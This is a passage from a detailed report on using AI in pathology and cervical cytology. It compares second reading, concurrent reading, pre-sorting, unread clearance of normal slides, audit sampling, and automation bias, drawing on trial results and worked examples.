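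These reviews changed 21 reports, or 5.4%. In five cases (1.3%), panels of doctors thought the change could have affected the patient's treatment or monitoring. Three of these changes revised the grade. In the other two cases, the pathologist had planned to report the biopsy as benign, but the review found a low-grade cancer in one and a suspicious area in the other.

Second reading by the AI caught one cancer among the 293 eventually diagnosed. The pathologist had seen the tiny area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain. He or she expected the AI to flag the area, which it did. Browning and colleagues think the pathologist acted differently because he or she knew the AI would read the case afterwards. More cancers may have been missed, because no independent panel re-read the biopsies and any cancer that both the pathologist and the AI missed would have gone undetected.

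Most of the benefit came from grading. The AI and the pathologists agreed only moderately on grades (kappa 0.51 at one hospital and 0.38 at the other), which explains many of the reviews. Reviews changed the grade in 19 cases, but the final grade matched the AI's in only nine. In the other ten, the AI prompted a useful review even though the reviewers disagreed with its grade. Some of these changes might also have happened if a colleague had looked at more cases.

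The third hospital gave up on second reading after 11 cases because the data entry and compulsory reviews took too long. A hospital outside a study would have less data to enter, but it would still have to do the reviews.

### Concurrent reading

In concurrent reading, the AI processes the slides beforehand and its marks are available when the pathologist opens the case. This could save time, because the pathologist can go straight to suspicious areas, but a wrong output can also influence the diagnosis from the start. *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* describes an experiment with liver cancers in which 11 pathologists did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

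Pathologists in Utrecht tried concurrent reading on sentinel lymph nodes from people with breast cancer, in a trial called CONFIDENT-B. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) describes how the laboratory alternated every two weeks between reading with and without AI, with 100 specimens in the AI group and 90 in the control group. The software, from the Danish company Visiopharm, outlined suspicious cells in red, orange or yellow, with red for the most probable. If pathologists found no cancer on the H&E slides, they had to order immunohistochemistry, so no patient depended on the AI.

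The researchers measured how often pathologists needed the extra stain to find cancer in specimens that contained it. They needed it in 10 of 25 specimens with AI and 15 of 34 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI group happened to contain only four large deposits, compared with 13 in the control group, and pathologists rarely need a stain to find those. The positive result depends on a sensible adjustment for deposit size, after which the researchers calculated that AI lowered the risk of needing the stain by 32% (95% confidence interval 12% to 65%).

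The savings were modest because 154 of the 190 specimens still received the extra stain. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues estimate that the trial saved about €3,000 in stains, not counting the price of the software. Companies told them informally that €1–3 per image would be a reasonable price. For the roughly 945 H&E slides in the AI group, the software would have cost about €950 to €2,800, using up much of the saving.

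Pathologists seemed to read faster with AI, averaging 3 minutes 41 seconds per specimen, compared with 6 minutes 4 seconds without it. But there were only 27 timings, 23 of them of the same pathologist, and a researcher sat alongside with a stopwatch. The pathologists also knew that a stain would follow if they found nothing, so they may have searched less carefully than they otherwise would have.

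Pathologists using AI overlooked two deposits that were under 2 millimetres but large enough to affect treatment. The AI had outlined one of them in yellow and orange, and the researchers assume the pathologist skipped this outline. The AI drew an average of about seven yellow outlines per slide, nearly all around harmless tissue. Both the pathologist and the AI missed the other deposit, which lay in tissue burnt during surgery. The compulsory stain revealed both deposits. UMC Utrecht made AI assistance standard for breast cancer after the trial.

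The same laboratory then tested Paige Prostate Detect on biopsies from 82 men. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, report that the AI group used 45% fewer extra stains per patient found to have cancer. But the control group used these stains as standard, whereas the AI group could skip them on slides where the cancer was clear from the H&E stain. Pathologists without AI could have recognised some of those cancers too, so the different rules probably account for part of the reduction.

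The prostate trial did not find that AI saved reading time. Pathologists took a median of 139 seconds per slide with AI and 112 seconds without, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that the extra stain already helps pathologists find cancer quickly. In *AI for pathologists*, a study of 172 lymph-node slides, the mean reading time was 54.7 seconds without help, 42.1 seconds with AI and 26.2 seconds with the stain. Replacing the stain with AI could therefore save the laboratory money but slow the pathologist down.

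In the last phase of Articulate Pro, pathologists could open the AI's results whenever they liked, so the phase combined concurrent reading with reading on request. Browning and colleagues compared this phase with the period before pathologists had the AI.

| Hospital | Change in average time from receipt to report (95% confidence interval) | Odds that a case needed immunohistochemistry, compared with before |
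|---|---|---|
| A | 30.1 hours shorter (19.5 to 40.7 shorter) | 0.50 |
| B | 6.4 hours longer (7.8 shorter to 20.6 longer) | 0.43 |
| C | 28.9 hours shorter (61.1 shorter to 3.4 longer) | 0.33 |

Only hospital A's reduction in reporting time is statistically clear. Hospital B has two pathologists read every case and times its reports to the meeting at which doctors plan treatment, which may explain why AI made no difference to reporting time there. The fall in extra stains is more convincing because it occurred at all three hospitals and remained after the researchers allowed for differences in diagnoses. But the study had no comparison hospitals without AI, and pathologists might have ordered fewer stains over the two years anyway. The overall proportions of diagnoses and grades did not change significantly, which is evidence against a large increase in errors, but a few missed cancers would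 not have noticeably changed those proportions.

A hospital laboratory in Antwerp had a similar experience with Ibex's prostate software in routine use. Deman, Broeckx and colleagues (2025), in *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory*, compared 528 cases from 2023 with 526 from 2024 and found fewer extra stains and shorter turnaround times. The software also saves some typing by filling in part of the report, which the pathologist corrects and approves.

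All these studies compare AI with no AI, so they don't show which arrangement is best. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* suggests several possible roles for a new prostate AI without choosing among them. Outside pathology, *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians saw an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. They took an average of 631 seconds per case when they saw the AI's opinion first and 688 seconds when they saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance.

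### Reading on request

Pathologists who ask for the AI's opinion only when in doubt create few unnecessary reviews. But the AI then cannot correct mistakes they do not suspect, and such mistakes were common in Elmore and colleagues' breast study. If the pathologists in the worked example had doubts about only half of the 20 cancers they missed, consulting the AI only when in doubt could recover at most ten.

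The software also has to be quick. One of the English hospitals exported its slides to the AI overnight, so a pathologist who wanted the AI's opinion on a new case would have had to wait until the next day. A hospital could avoid the delay by running the AI on every slide and hiding the results until someone asked, but it would have to pay to process them all.

A pathologist could use AI to help decide whether a doubtful area needs an extra stain. Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry*, tested this on 510 stored slides from laboratories in Norway, France and Switzerland. The original pathologists had ordered a basal-cell stain for every slide, and 40% to 59% of each laboratory's slides had turned out to be benign. The AI estimated the probability of cancer from the H&E slide alone, and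 the researchers calculated what would have happened if the laboratory had stained only the slides above a chosen threshold.

| Laboratory | Slides with cancer | Cancers missed at a 50% threshold | Stains saved at a 50% threshold | Cancers missed at a 1% threshold | Stains saved at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 105 | 9 | 55% | 0 | 44% |
| France | 46 | 3 | 59% | 0 | 42% |
| Switzerland | 99 | 10 | 39% | 0 | 21% |

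Three of the 22 slides the AI missed at the 50% threshold contained high-grade cancer, the kind most likely to kill. All three came from the Norwegian hospital that had supplied slides for training the AI, so an unfamiliar laboratory did not cause these misses. The tissue was crushed and folded and the cancers looked unusual, but two pathologists still recognised them as high-grade from the H&E slides and thought a human reader would be very unlikely to miss them.

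Most of the other missed slides contained only tiny, ambiguous areas. When one of the pathologists re-read all 22 without knowing the original diagnoses, he gave 16 an uncertain diagnosis and asked for a stain. The AI therefore seems to share people's difficulty with small, doubtful cancers, which reduces the benefit of having two readers. But it can also miss a dangerous cancer that a person would notice, so relying on it alone is risky.

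The three high-grade cases also show that pathologists order stains for different reasons. The original pathologists had ordered an additional stain to check that the cancer came from the prostate. An AI that reports only the probability of cancer cannot confirm this, however accurate it is.

With a threshold of 1%, the AI missed no cancers and still saved 36% of the stains overall. But the test included 250 slides with cancer, so the true miss rate could still be about 1.2%. The study was retrospective, so no pathologist had to decide whether to trust the AI and skip a stain. Blilie and colleagues suggest that pathologists begin by ordering stains as usual and comparing the results with the AI's predictions. This would save nothing at first, but it would give them the local evidence that many want.

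### Pre-sorting

In pre-sorting, the AI processes cases before anyone reads them and moves the suspicious ones to the front of the queue. Suppose a department has 100 cases waiting, 20 of them with cancer, and reads 20 a day. In random order, it reaches a cancer on the third day, on average. If the AI flags 19 of the cancers and eight benign cases, and pathologists read those first, they will have read all 19 cancers by early on the second day. The remaining cancer is among the 73 unflagged cases, and they may not reach it until the fifth day.

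The department does the same amount of reading, but the patients who most need treatment get their results sooner, while those with unflagged cases wait longer. If new suspicious cases keep arriving and always go first, an unflagged cancer could wait a very long time unless the department limits the wait. A reassuring label might also make a pathologist look less carefully, so some departments may prefer to change the order without showing pathologists the labels.

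AI can also order extra stains in advance. *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies* (Chatrian, Colling and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that identifies biopsies likely to need them. The pathologist can then read the H&E slide and the stain together instead of opening the case twice. Blilie and colleagues point out that this model learned to imitate pathologists' requests, so it may also imitate their excessive caution. It could make reporting faster without reducing the number of stains.

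AI could be more useful where laboratories already order stains for every patient. Of 16 Dutch laboratories that answered van Dooijeweert and colleagues' survey, 12 always ordered stains for sentinel nodes before a pathologist looked at the H&E slides. If these laboratories ran AI first and a pathologist confirmed the obvious cancers, they could skip the stain for those nodes, but they would lose some of the speed that comes from having every stain ready in advance.

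There is less evidence from routine practice for pre-sorting than for the other arrangements. El-Khoury and Zaatari mention that NHS Wales is piloting another Paige product to sort cases from several tissue types, but they give no results.

### Whether it saves labour

If pathologists must still read every case, AI may improve accuracy but will save them little work. This is a problem for hospitals that want AI mainly because they are short of staff. David Gibbs, who directs a pathology network in south-west England, warns in *Can Technology Make Pathology More Human?* (Bristow, 2026) that demand could rise by another 20% within a few years, and he sees AI as part of the answer.

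Supporters reply that a department can save time without leaving any case unread, because laboratory staff cut and stain fewer sections, pathologists find suspicious areas faster, and urgent cases spend less time in the queue. The evidence for fewer stains is good, at least in prostate biopsies, but the evidence for faster reading is mixed. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* reports that Paige Prostate reduced the time to evaluate a slide by 21.9% and diagnostic time by 65.5%, but the Utrecht trial of Paige Prostate Detect found no time saved per slide. Reports can also arrive sooner without any reduction in work, since a case may spend most of the wait queued for a stain or for someone to open it.

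Even a real time saving on prostate biopsies would do little to reduce a whole department's workload. Hospital A in Articulate Pro reports about 1,000 prostate biopsies a year and handled around 60,000 cases of all kinds in 2022–2024, so prostate biopsies make up at most about 5% of its cases. If AI cut the reading time for those by 22%, it would free about 1% of the pathologists' reading time, or somewhat more if prostate cases take longer than average. To offset a 20% rise in demand, a department would need similar tools for most other kinds of tissue, or permission to leave some slides unread.

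## Supervision in which some slides are never read by a person

Since 1998, American laboratories have been allowed to report some Pap smears that no person has read. Cervical screening was a natural place to start because the samples are all of one kind and most are normal. Cytotechnologists also already reported negative smears without a pathologist seeing them, so machines took over work that doctors had delegated long before.

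### AutoPap

The machine, AutoPap, was made by the American company NeoPath. In September 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it only for rechecking smears that a person had already read. NeoPath wanted it to read first. According to *In Brief*, an item in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, a panel of FDA advisers recommended against this in September 1996 and asked for prospective studies comparing the machine with ordinary reading. NeoPath then tested AutoPap on more than 25,000 slides at five laboratories. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that the machine missed less disease and raised fewer false alarms than current practice. The FDA approved it as a first reader in May 1998.

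AutoPap scored each smear for how likely it was to contain abnormal cells. Beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the FDA record, gives the terms of the approval. Out of 10,000 smears that the machine could process, the laboratory could report up to 2,500 of the lowest-scoring as negative without anyone looking at them. Cytotechnologists read the other 7,500, and the machine had to pick at least 1,500 of the highest-scoring smears for a second human reading. People therefore did about 9,000 readings instead of 10,000, and concentrated them on the more suspicious slides.

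The laboratory could not use AutoPap on smears it had classed as high risk. This exclusion probably did as much for safety as the scoring did. If only 1 smear in 200 comes from a woman with serious disease, a machine that picked its 2,500 smears at random would clear only about 12 or 13 such women. The scoring had to reduce that already low number.

### Systems that show a person selected cells

AutoPap's competitors used similar technology, but a person still looked at every slide. PAPNET, which the FDA also approved in 1995, rechecked smears that a cytotechnologist had called negative. A neural network chose 128 images of the most suspicious cells, and a person reviewed them and decided whether to go back to the microscope.

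The ThinPrep Imaging System selects 22 small areas of each slide before a person first reads it, according to its labelling, Cytyc's *Imaging System*. A motorised microscope then takes the cytotechnologist to each area in turn. If all 22 look normal, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative; otherwise, they must examine the whole slide. In a trial whose main analysis included 9,550 women, sensitivity for borderline or worse changes rose from 75.6% with ordinary reading to 82.0% with the machine. Sensitivity for low-grade or worse changes did not clearly differ. The company also tested 33 slides with known cancer, and in every case the 22 areas included cells that would have prompted a full examination.

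Hologic's newer Genius system replaces the microscope with a screen. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a neural network that searches a slide of 5,000 to 100,000 cells and displays 30 images, with another 30 available on request. The reviewer must look at the whole gallery before making a diagnosis and can explore the rest of the slide. *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening* (Cantley, Jing and colleagues, 2024) compared Genius with a microscope on 319 cases at the University of Michigan. Readers matched the original diagnosis slightly more often with Genius (62.1% against 55.8%) and took 3.2 minutes per reading instead of 5.9. One of the researchers worked for Hologic.

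| System | What the machine selects | What a person sees | Slides that nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPap | Low-scoring smears to clear, others to read twice | The whole smear, unless the machine has cleared it | Up to 25% |
| PAPNET | 128 images from each smear already called negative | The whole smear first, then the images | None |
| ThinPrep Imaging System | 22 areas of each slide | The 22 areas, and the whole slide if any looks abnormal | None |
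| Genius | 30 images, expandable to 60 | The gallery, with the whole slide on the same screen | None |

The last column exaggerates the difference between AutoPap and the other systems. A cytotechnologist who reports a ThinPrep slide after viewing 22 areas has not seen most of its cells, and cannot recognise abnormal cells that the machine failed to select. Human review can also become very brief. In *Assessment of Efficacy and Accuracy of Cervical Cytology Screening With Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AICyte system, pathologists averaged 55 seconds per case over the first 3,000 cases and 13 seconds over the last 6,000. Practice may have made them more efficient, but a 13-second review is a weak safeguard.

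### The Manchester trial

The best evidence on clearing smears that no person has read comes from a randomised trial in Greater Manchester. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) included samples from 72,837 women and assigned about two-thirds of them to be read twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a machine's help. Doctors acted on whichever result was worse. The trial used the ThinPrep system and FocalPoint, a later version of AutoPap that could still mark slides as needing no further review. The researchers counted biopsy-confirmed cases of CIN2+, meaning cancer or precancer of at least moderate grade.

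Machine-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than ordinary reading in relative terms, or 6.3 percentage points in absolute terms. Cytoscreeners, the British equivalent of cytotechnologists, screened 60–80% more slides a day with the machine, but most found the work more monotonous. In most of the missed cases, the machine had displayed the abnormal cells and the cytoscreeners had not recognised them as abnormal.

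FocalPoint's clearances were much more reliable. It marked 22% of slides as needing no further review, and these accounted for only 3.1% of the CIN2+ that the trial detected. Some samples came from women already attending a hospital clinic after an abnormal result. Kitchener and colleagues estimate that the laboratory would have missed less than 1% of the CIN2+ if it had restricted clearance to routine screening samples.

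The trial tested the clearances fairly well, because a person had also read each cleared slide as usual. But a woman whose disease both the person and the machine had missed usually had no biopsy, so the true miss rate was probably somewhat higher than the trial measured. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing assisted reading but thought clearing slides unread deserved further consideration, since it would have saved staff time and money.

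### Newer cytology trials

The machines in Manchester used older methods than today's AI. In 2026, Xue and colleagues reported a randomised crossover trial with slides from 1,920 Chinese women. Four cytopathologists with one to three years' experience read every slide twice, once with AI and once with a microscope, at least four weeks apart. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 71.3% to 85.7% and their median reading time fell from 175 to 31 seconds, while specificity hardly changed.

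The AI was more sensitive alone than doctors were when using it, but less specific. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 84.0% for the AI alone, and a specificity of 86.5% for doctors using it. The doctors must therefore have dismissed some correct warnings as well as some false ones. More experienced readers might have dismissed fewer correct warnings.

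Based on the trial's results, a laboratory using the AI to clear slides could have left about 84% of the normal ones unread, far more than AutoPap could clear. The laboratory would have missed about 8% of the abnormal slides, but none with high-grade changes or cancer. That would be a very good result if it held in routine use. However, the trial's reference standard was a consensus of senior cytopathologists, without biopsies, so it could not count disease that they had overlooked.

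A trial in which the AI cleared slides would be more informative. *Improving the accuracy and efficiency of abnormal cervical squamous cell detection* describes a system that uses AI risk scores to set aside probable negatives and leaves cytologists to read the rest, much as AutoPap did in 1998. In *Clinical-grade autonomous cytopathology through whole-slide edge tomography*, Nitta, Sugiyama and colleagues (2026) present a system that scans each slide at up to 40 depths and counts its abnormal cells. On 1,124 samples from four Japanese centres, the area under the curve for high-grade changes ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. The counts therefore separate normal from abnormal slides well, but this result doesn't show how many slides the system could safely clear, because that depends on the cut-off. Nitta and colleagues say that existing AI tools for cytology depend on human oversight.

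### Why unread clearance did not spread

AutoPap's approach did not become standard, which is odd given the Manchester results. Part of the reason may be that the machine that cleared slides without a person reading them was also used for assisted reading, which had done badly. Many pathologists are also reluctant to sign off cases that nobody has read. Cost is not an obvious explanation, because the Manchester trial found a saving even after counting the equipment.

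The biggest reason is probably the switch to testing for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. Stanek-Widera, Borowczak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology*, explain that many screening programmes now test for HPV first and examine cells mainly from women who test positive. Laboratories therefore never make most of the slides that AutoPap would have cleared.

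The slides that remain are also riskier to clear. In Manchester, about 1.5% of the women in the double-reading group had CIN2+. If FocalPoint cleared 22% of their slides, including 3.1% of the CIN2+ cases, about 1 in 470 cleared women would have CIN2+. If 15% of HPV-positive women have CIN2+ and the machine clears the same shares of slides and cases, about 1 in 47 cleared women would have it, a risk few doctors would accept.

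With HPV testing, though, a woman who tests negative is usually cleared without anyone looking at her cells. Health services accepted this after very large trials with years of follow-up. In 2014 Guglielmo Ronco and colleagues combined four European trials covering more than 176,000 women and found that HPV testing gave 60–70% better protection against invasive cancer than cytology. No AI that reads slides has comparable evidence. But the acceptance of HPV testing suggests doctors will accept a negative result from a machine if researchers have shown what happens to patients afterwards.

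### Clearing normal biopsies

Tissue has no equivalent of the HPV test, and departments still receive many biopsies that turn out to be normal. Large-bowel biopsies are a good candidate for clearance by AI alone. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) say in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that these biopsies make up about 10% of the tissue samples sent to laboratories and that 30–40% of them are normal.

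In *Screening of normal endoscopic large bowel biopsies with interpretable graph learning* (2023), Simon Graham and colleagues tested a model meant to identify normal biopsies that pathologists would not need to read. The model measures features that pathologists use, such as the shape of the glands and the types of cell around them, and combines them into a score. The researchers trained it on slides from one English hospital and tested it on 1,537 slides from three others, two English and one Portuguese, where the area under the curve averaged 0.97. With the cut-off set to catch 99% of abnormal slides, pathologists could have skipped about 55% of the normal ones. The study was retrospective, so no hospital left any slides unread.

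Developers have also built models for duodenal biopsies, which doctors often take to look for coeliac disease. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, one model for diagnosing the disease had a sensitivity and specificity above 95% on about 650 slides from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data. But a biopsy without coeliac disease could still contain a parasite or a lymphoma, and a model with only two possible outputs would have to label that biopsy "not coeliac". To clear a biopsy without a pathologist, software has to rule out everything a pathologist might have found.

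Developers cannot collect thousands of examples of every rare disease. In anomaly detection, they instead train a model only on normal tissue and common findings, then measure how far each new slide departs from them. Jonas Dippel and colleagues reported in 2024 that the ten most common findings made up about 90% of the stomach and bowel biopsies they had collected, while the other 10% included 56 diseases. Their best model detected these diseases without having trained on them, with an area under the curve of 0.95 for the stomach and 0.91 for the bowel.

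This approach is better suited to clearance than a model with a fixed list of diseases, but it works best when the disease looks very different from normal tissue. According to Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies*, Dippel and colleagues found that the approach was highly accurate on unfamiliar cancers but missed some subtle changes. A biopsy with slightly too many inflammatory cells may be closer to the average normal biopsy than a badly cut healthy biopsy is. If a laboratory set the cut-off low enough to catch the first kind, it would also have to read many of the second.

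### Choosing a cut-off

The cut-off determines how much work the AI saves and how much disease it misses. Suppose a laboratory network receives 10,000 large-bowel biopsies a year, 3,500 normal and 6,500 abnormal. The AI scores each biopsy by how likely it is to be abnormal and clears those below the cut-off. The middle row of this table uses Graham and colleagues' figures as if they applied to whole biopsies, and the other two rows are invented.

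| Cut-off | Abnormal biopsies caught | Normal biopsies cleared | Total cleared | Abnormal biopsies cleared by mistake | Cleared biopsies that are normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 97% | 2,800 (80%) | 2,995 | 195 | 93.5% |
| Middle | 99% | 1,925 (55%) | 1,990 | 65 | 96.7% |
| Low | 99.8% | 875 (25%) | 888 | 13 | 98.5% |

Even with a sensitivity of 99%, about 1 in 31 of the patients the AI clears in this example has an abnormality, because abnormal biopsies are so common. Lowering the cut-off reduces the misses to 13 but gives up more than half of the savings.

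Missing a cancer could be fatal, but many abnormal biopsies are small benign polyps that the doctor removed while taking the sample, and missing one of those might only delay the next check-up. A single sensitivity figure counts both errors equally, so a laboratory should set a separate and much stricter limit for missed cancers.

### Delegated autonomy

Jia and colleagues propose letting the AI decide alone only in cases that meet several conditions, including one on its score. They call this "autonomous decision support" and use COBIx, a tool based on Graham and colleagues' model, as a worked example. Three of the eight researchers have ties to Histofy, a pathology AI company. COBIx first rejects slides that are blurred, folded, short of tissue or from the wrong part of the gut. It then classifies the rest as normal or as one of four abnormal types, based on whether the problem is a growth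 and whether it is urgent.

A pathologist reads every slide that COBIx classifies as abnormal or cannot classify confidently. Even when COBIx is confident that a slide is normal, a pathologist must read the case if the endoscopist, the doctor who examined the bowel with a camera, saw anything abnormal. A pathologist must also read it if the patient has had a transplant, because the immune damage that can follow is too rare for COBIx to have learned to recognise. COBIx reports a case alone only when the biopsy and the endoscopy both look normal and nothing in the patient's history requires a pathologist to read it.

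The endoscopy rule could let the AI clear more biopsies than a lower cut-off would, without missing more abnormal ones. With the middle cut-off in the example, the AI clears 1,925 normal biopsies and wrongly clears 65 abnormal ones. Suppose the endoscopist saw something abnormal in 385 of the patients with normal biopsies and 52 of those with abnormal ones. If pathologists read those 437 biopsies, the AI still clears 1,553, including 13 abnormal ones. The low cut-off also misses 13 but clears only 888.

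The rule has one serious weakness, which is microscopic colitis, a common cause of chronic watery diarrhoea. The bowel usually looks normal through the camera, so doctors take biopsies specifically to find the disease. A normal endoscopy can't rule it out, and the AI has to recognise fairly subtle inflammation by itself. The laboratory could send all biopsies from people with chronic diarrhoea to a pathologist, but these patients make up a large share of those who have a biopsy despite a normal-looking bowel. Jia and colleagues suggest a similar exception for spirochetosis, an infection that changes the tissue very little, if a doctor suspects it.

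The AI's confidence score can also be wrong. If it gives each slide in a group a 90% chance of being normal, about 90% of them should be normal. Developers have to check this because neural networks tend to be overconfident. The networks may be especially overconfident about slides unlike any in their training data, so Jia and colleagues don't want to rely on the score alone.

### Comparison with human misses

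Developers often argue that an AI should be allowed to clear slides once it misses no more disease than a pathologist does. That standard is too low when pathologists still read the remaining slides. Disease now has two ways of going undetected, because either the AI or the pathologist can call it normal, so the misses add up:

extra misses = abnormal biopsies the AI clears × share of them that pathologists would have caught

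Suppose pathologists reading all 10,000 biopsies would miss 65 of the 6,500 abnormal ones, or 1%. Under the endoscopy rule, the AI wrongly clears 13 abnormal biopsies, ten of which pathologists would have caught. Pathologists still miss 62 among the biopsies they read, so the total missed rises from 65 to 75, even though the AI's miss rate is only 0.2%.

The AI can make up for this by helping with the cases it does not clear. If it warns pathologists when they are about to report a probably abnormal biopsy as normal, and these warnings prevent 20 of their 62 misses, the total number of misses falls to 55. Jia and colleagues cite a retrospective study of mammograms by Christian Leibig and colleagues in which the AI both cleared cases and warned radiologists. Sensitivity was 2.6% higher and specificity 1.0% higher than for radiologists working alone. Clearance may therefore be safer when the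 AI also checks the pathologists than when it is used only to save labour.

This would save little reading time at first. The AI in the example clears about 16% of large-bowel biopsies, but normal biopsies are usually the quickest to read. If each takes a third of the average time, clearing them saves about 5% of the time spent on large-bowel biopsies. If large-bowel biopsies make up a tenth of a department's reading time, that is about 0.5% of the total. Patients with normal results might also benefit by hearing sooner.

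Jia and colleagues raise another objection, which concerns training. Trainees learn what normal tissue looks like by reading a great deal of it. If the AI takes most of the normal biopsies, they may get too little practice and start to see disease where there is none. Experienced pathologists might also come to expect abnormality in every case. A department could give trainees some of the cleared slides to read, but this would reduce the savings.

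Radiology has gone further. *AI in Practice*, a 2026 event page from the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, reports that the imaging company Sectra bought Oxipit, whose software clears normal chest examinations without a radiologist, but for pathology Sectra offers AI that supports the pathologist. Jia and colleagues say that regulators had approved no AI device for autonomous use, but they overlook AutoPap and a tool for diabetic eye disease that the FDA authorised in 2018.

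### Sampling audits

If nobody routinely reads the slides the AI clears, pathologists can still supervise it by reading a random sample of them. This checks how well the AI's rule for clearing slides works overall, but not each patient's diagnosis, because most of the patients affected will not be in the sample.

*The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes such an audit in a programme where AI read samples from about 700,000 women in Hubei province, China. Technicians only briefly reviewed the slides the AI classified as normal. Cytologists then fully re-read a random tenth of these, 63,811 slides, mixed in with all the slides the AI had classified as abnormal. The cytologists did not know the AI's results, so they could not skim the slides it had classified as normal.

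The cytologists called 578 of the 63,811 slides abnormal, or 0.9%. Most of these were borderline, but 65 were more worrying. If the same rates held across the roughly 643,000 slides that the AI classified as normal, cytologists would have called about 5,800 of them abnormal, including about 650 more worrying ones. Only 24 of the 578 women had a biopsy, and one of them had severe precancer. That implies about ten such cases among all the women whose slides the AI classified as normal, but because this estimate is based on a single case, the true number could plausibly be from below one to more than 50. Some of the women who had no biopsy may also have had disease.

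The sampling also affects the study's main comparison. Bao and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company that made the AI, report that cytologists called 23 women with CIN2+ normal, while the AI called only one normal. But the cytologists read every slide the AI had flagged and only a tenth of those it had passed, so the AI's one miss represents about ten among all the slides it passed. The AI may still have done better, but the 23-to-one count is much weaker evidence of that than it appears.

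Audits are good at detecting sudden failures. Suppose the bowel laboratory re-reads 10% of the 1,553 biopsies its AI clears each year. If a new scanner increases the AI's misses from 13 a year to 130, the audit should find about 13 of them, enough to show that something is wrong. In a normal year it should find one or two, with about a 25% chance of finding none. To show with reasonable confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared biopsies are abnormal, pathologists would have to re-read about 3,000 without finding a miss, which would take 19 years at this rate.

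A random audit also does nothing for the 90% of patients it leaves out. A laboratory can catch more misses by re-reading the slides that scored just below the cut-off, much as AutoPap chose suspicious smears for a second reading. But these slides will contain more disease than the rest, so their miss rate would overstate the rate for all cleared slides. A sensible audit would include both a random sample and slides near the cut-off, and report the results separately. The laboratory could also check years later whether any patients it had cleared had developed or been found to have cancer, which would catch errors that a second pathologist might repeat.

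### A workflow without pathologists

A more radical possibility is El-Khoury and Zaatari's future without pathologists, in which the patient's own doctor acts on the AI's diagnosis. The case for replacing pathologists is strongest where they are scarce. Several African countries have fewer than one pathologist per million people, so a biopsy may wait for months or never reach one. An AI that was somewhat worse than a good pathologist could still save many lives there. In a rich country, where a pathologist is available but busy, the AI would have to be much better to justify the change.

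El-Khoury and Zaatari object that such a doctor could not easily challenge a wrong answer, but doctors cannot personally check a blood count or an HPV test either. They rely on the known error rates of those tests and on noticing when a result does not fit the patient. A surgeon whose patient has an obvious tumour would question a benign report whether a pathologist or an AI had written it. The objection is stronger when nothing else about the patient would contradict a wrong diagnosis, such as when the AI calls a small melanoma a harmless mole.

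When a surgeon removes a whole breast or length of bowel, a pathologist or specially trained assistant also has to decide which small pieces to put on slides. If that person leaves out the area with the cancer, an AI reading the slides can't find it. Small biopsies mostly avoid this problem because the laboratory processes all the tissue, so they would be the easiest place to start letting AI read slides alone.

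An AI working without a pathologist would also have to deal with whatever arrived, including samples from the wrong organ and diseases that nobody had anticipated. The narrow tools now on sale cannot do this. General models are more promising because they can take in the patient's history and suggest further tests as well as examine images. Hong, Liu and colleagues tested such models on cervical cytology in *Evaluating the performance of large language & visual-language models* (May 2025), but general models have improved so much since then that the results are a poor guide to those of late 2026. Stanek-Widera and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that AI should assist experts in cytology and not replace them, though most of the systems they reviewed were narrow tools.

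To find out whether a general model can replace a pathologist, researchers would need to test it on entire slides, where the important cells may occupy a tiny area, from every case a laboratory received over several months. Good scores on selected images would not be enough. Researchers would also need to count how often the model correctly flagged inadequate samples and cases it could not diagnose, as well as how often its diagnosis was right. A silent trial could measure all of this without putting any patient at risk.

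A model that passed would still need checking, because scanners, stains and patients change. For now, that means pathologists re-reading a sample of its cases. A hospital with no pathologist could send the sample to one elsewhere, but a health service that stopped training pathologists would, over several decades, run out of people able to do the checking.

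## How well pathologists catch the AI's mistakes

A pathologist's check of an AI's output is useful only if the pathologist notices the AI's mistakes. Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine so much that they accept its wrong advice or miss what it failed to flag. Pathologists can also make the opposite mistake and overrule an AI that is right. Both mistakes happen in experiments, and in a trial with a very accurate AI, pathologists lost far more accuracy by overruling it than by trusting it.

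### Estimating tumour cells with and without AI

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examines automation bias when pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a piece of tissue are tumour cells, which is a routine task. Laboratories need this figure for genetic testing because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Counting takes too long, so pathologists estimate by eye, and they often disagree.

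The researchers recruited 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of laboratory staff. Each estimated the percentage for 20 images alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. For half the images in each round, they had only ten seconds per image. The AI was a working model, so its mistakes were real. Its estimates were very accurate for about half the images and often far off for the rest.

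The AI helped on average, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with one.

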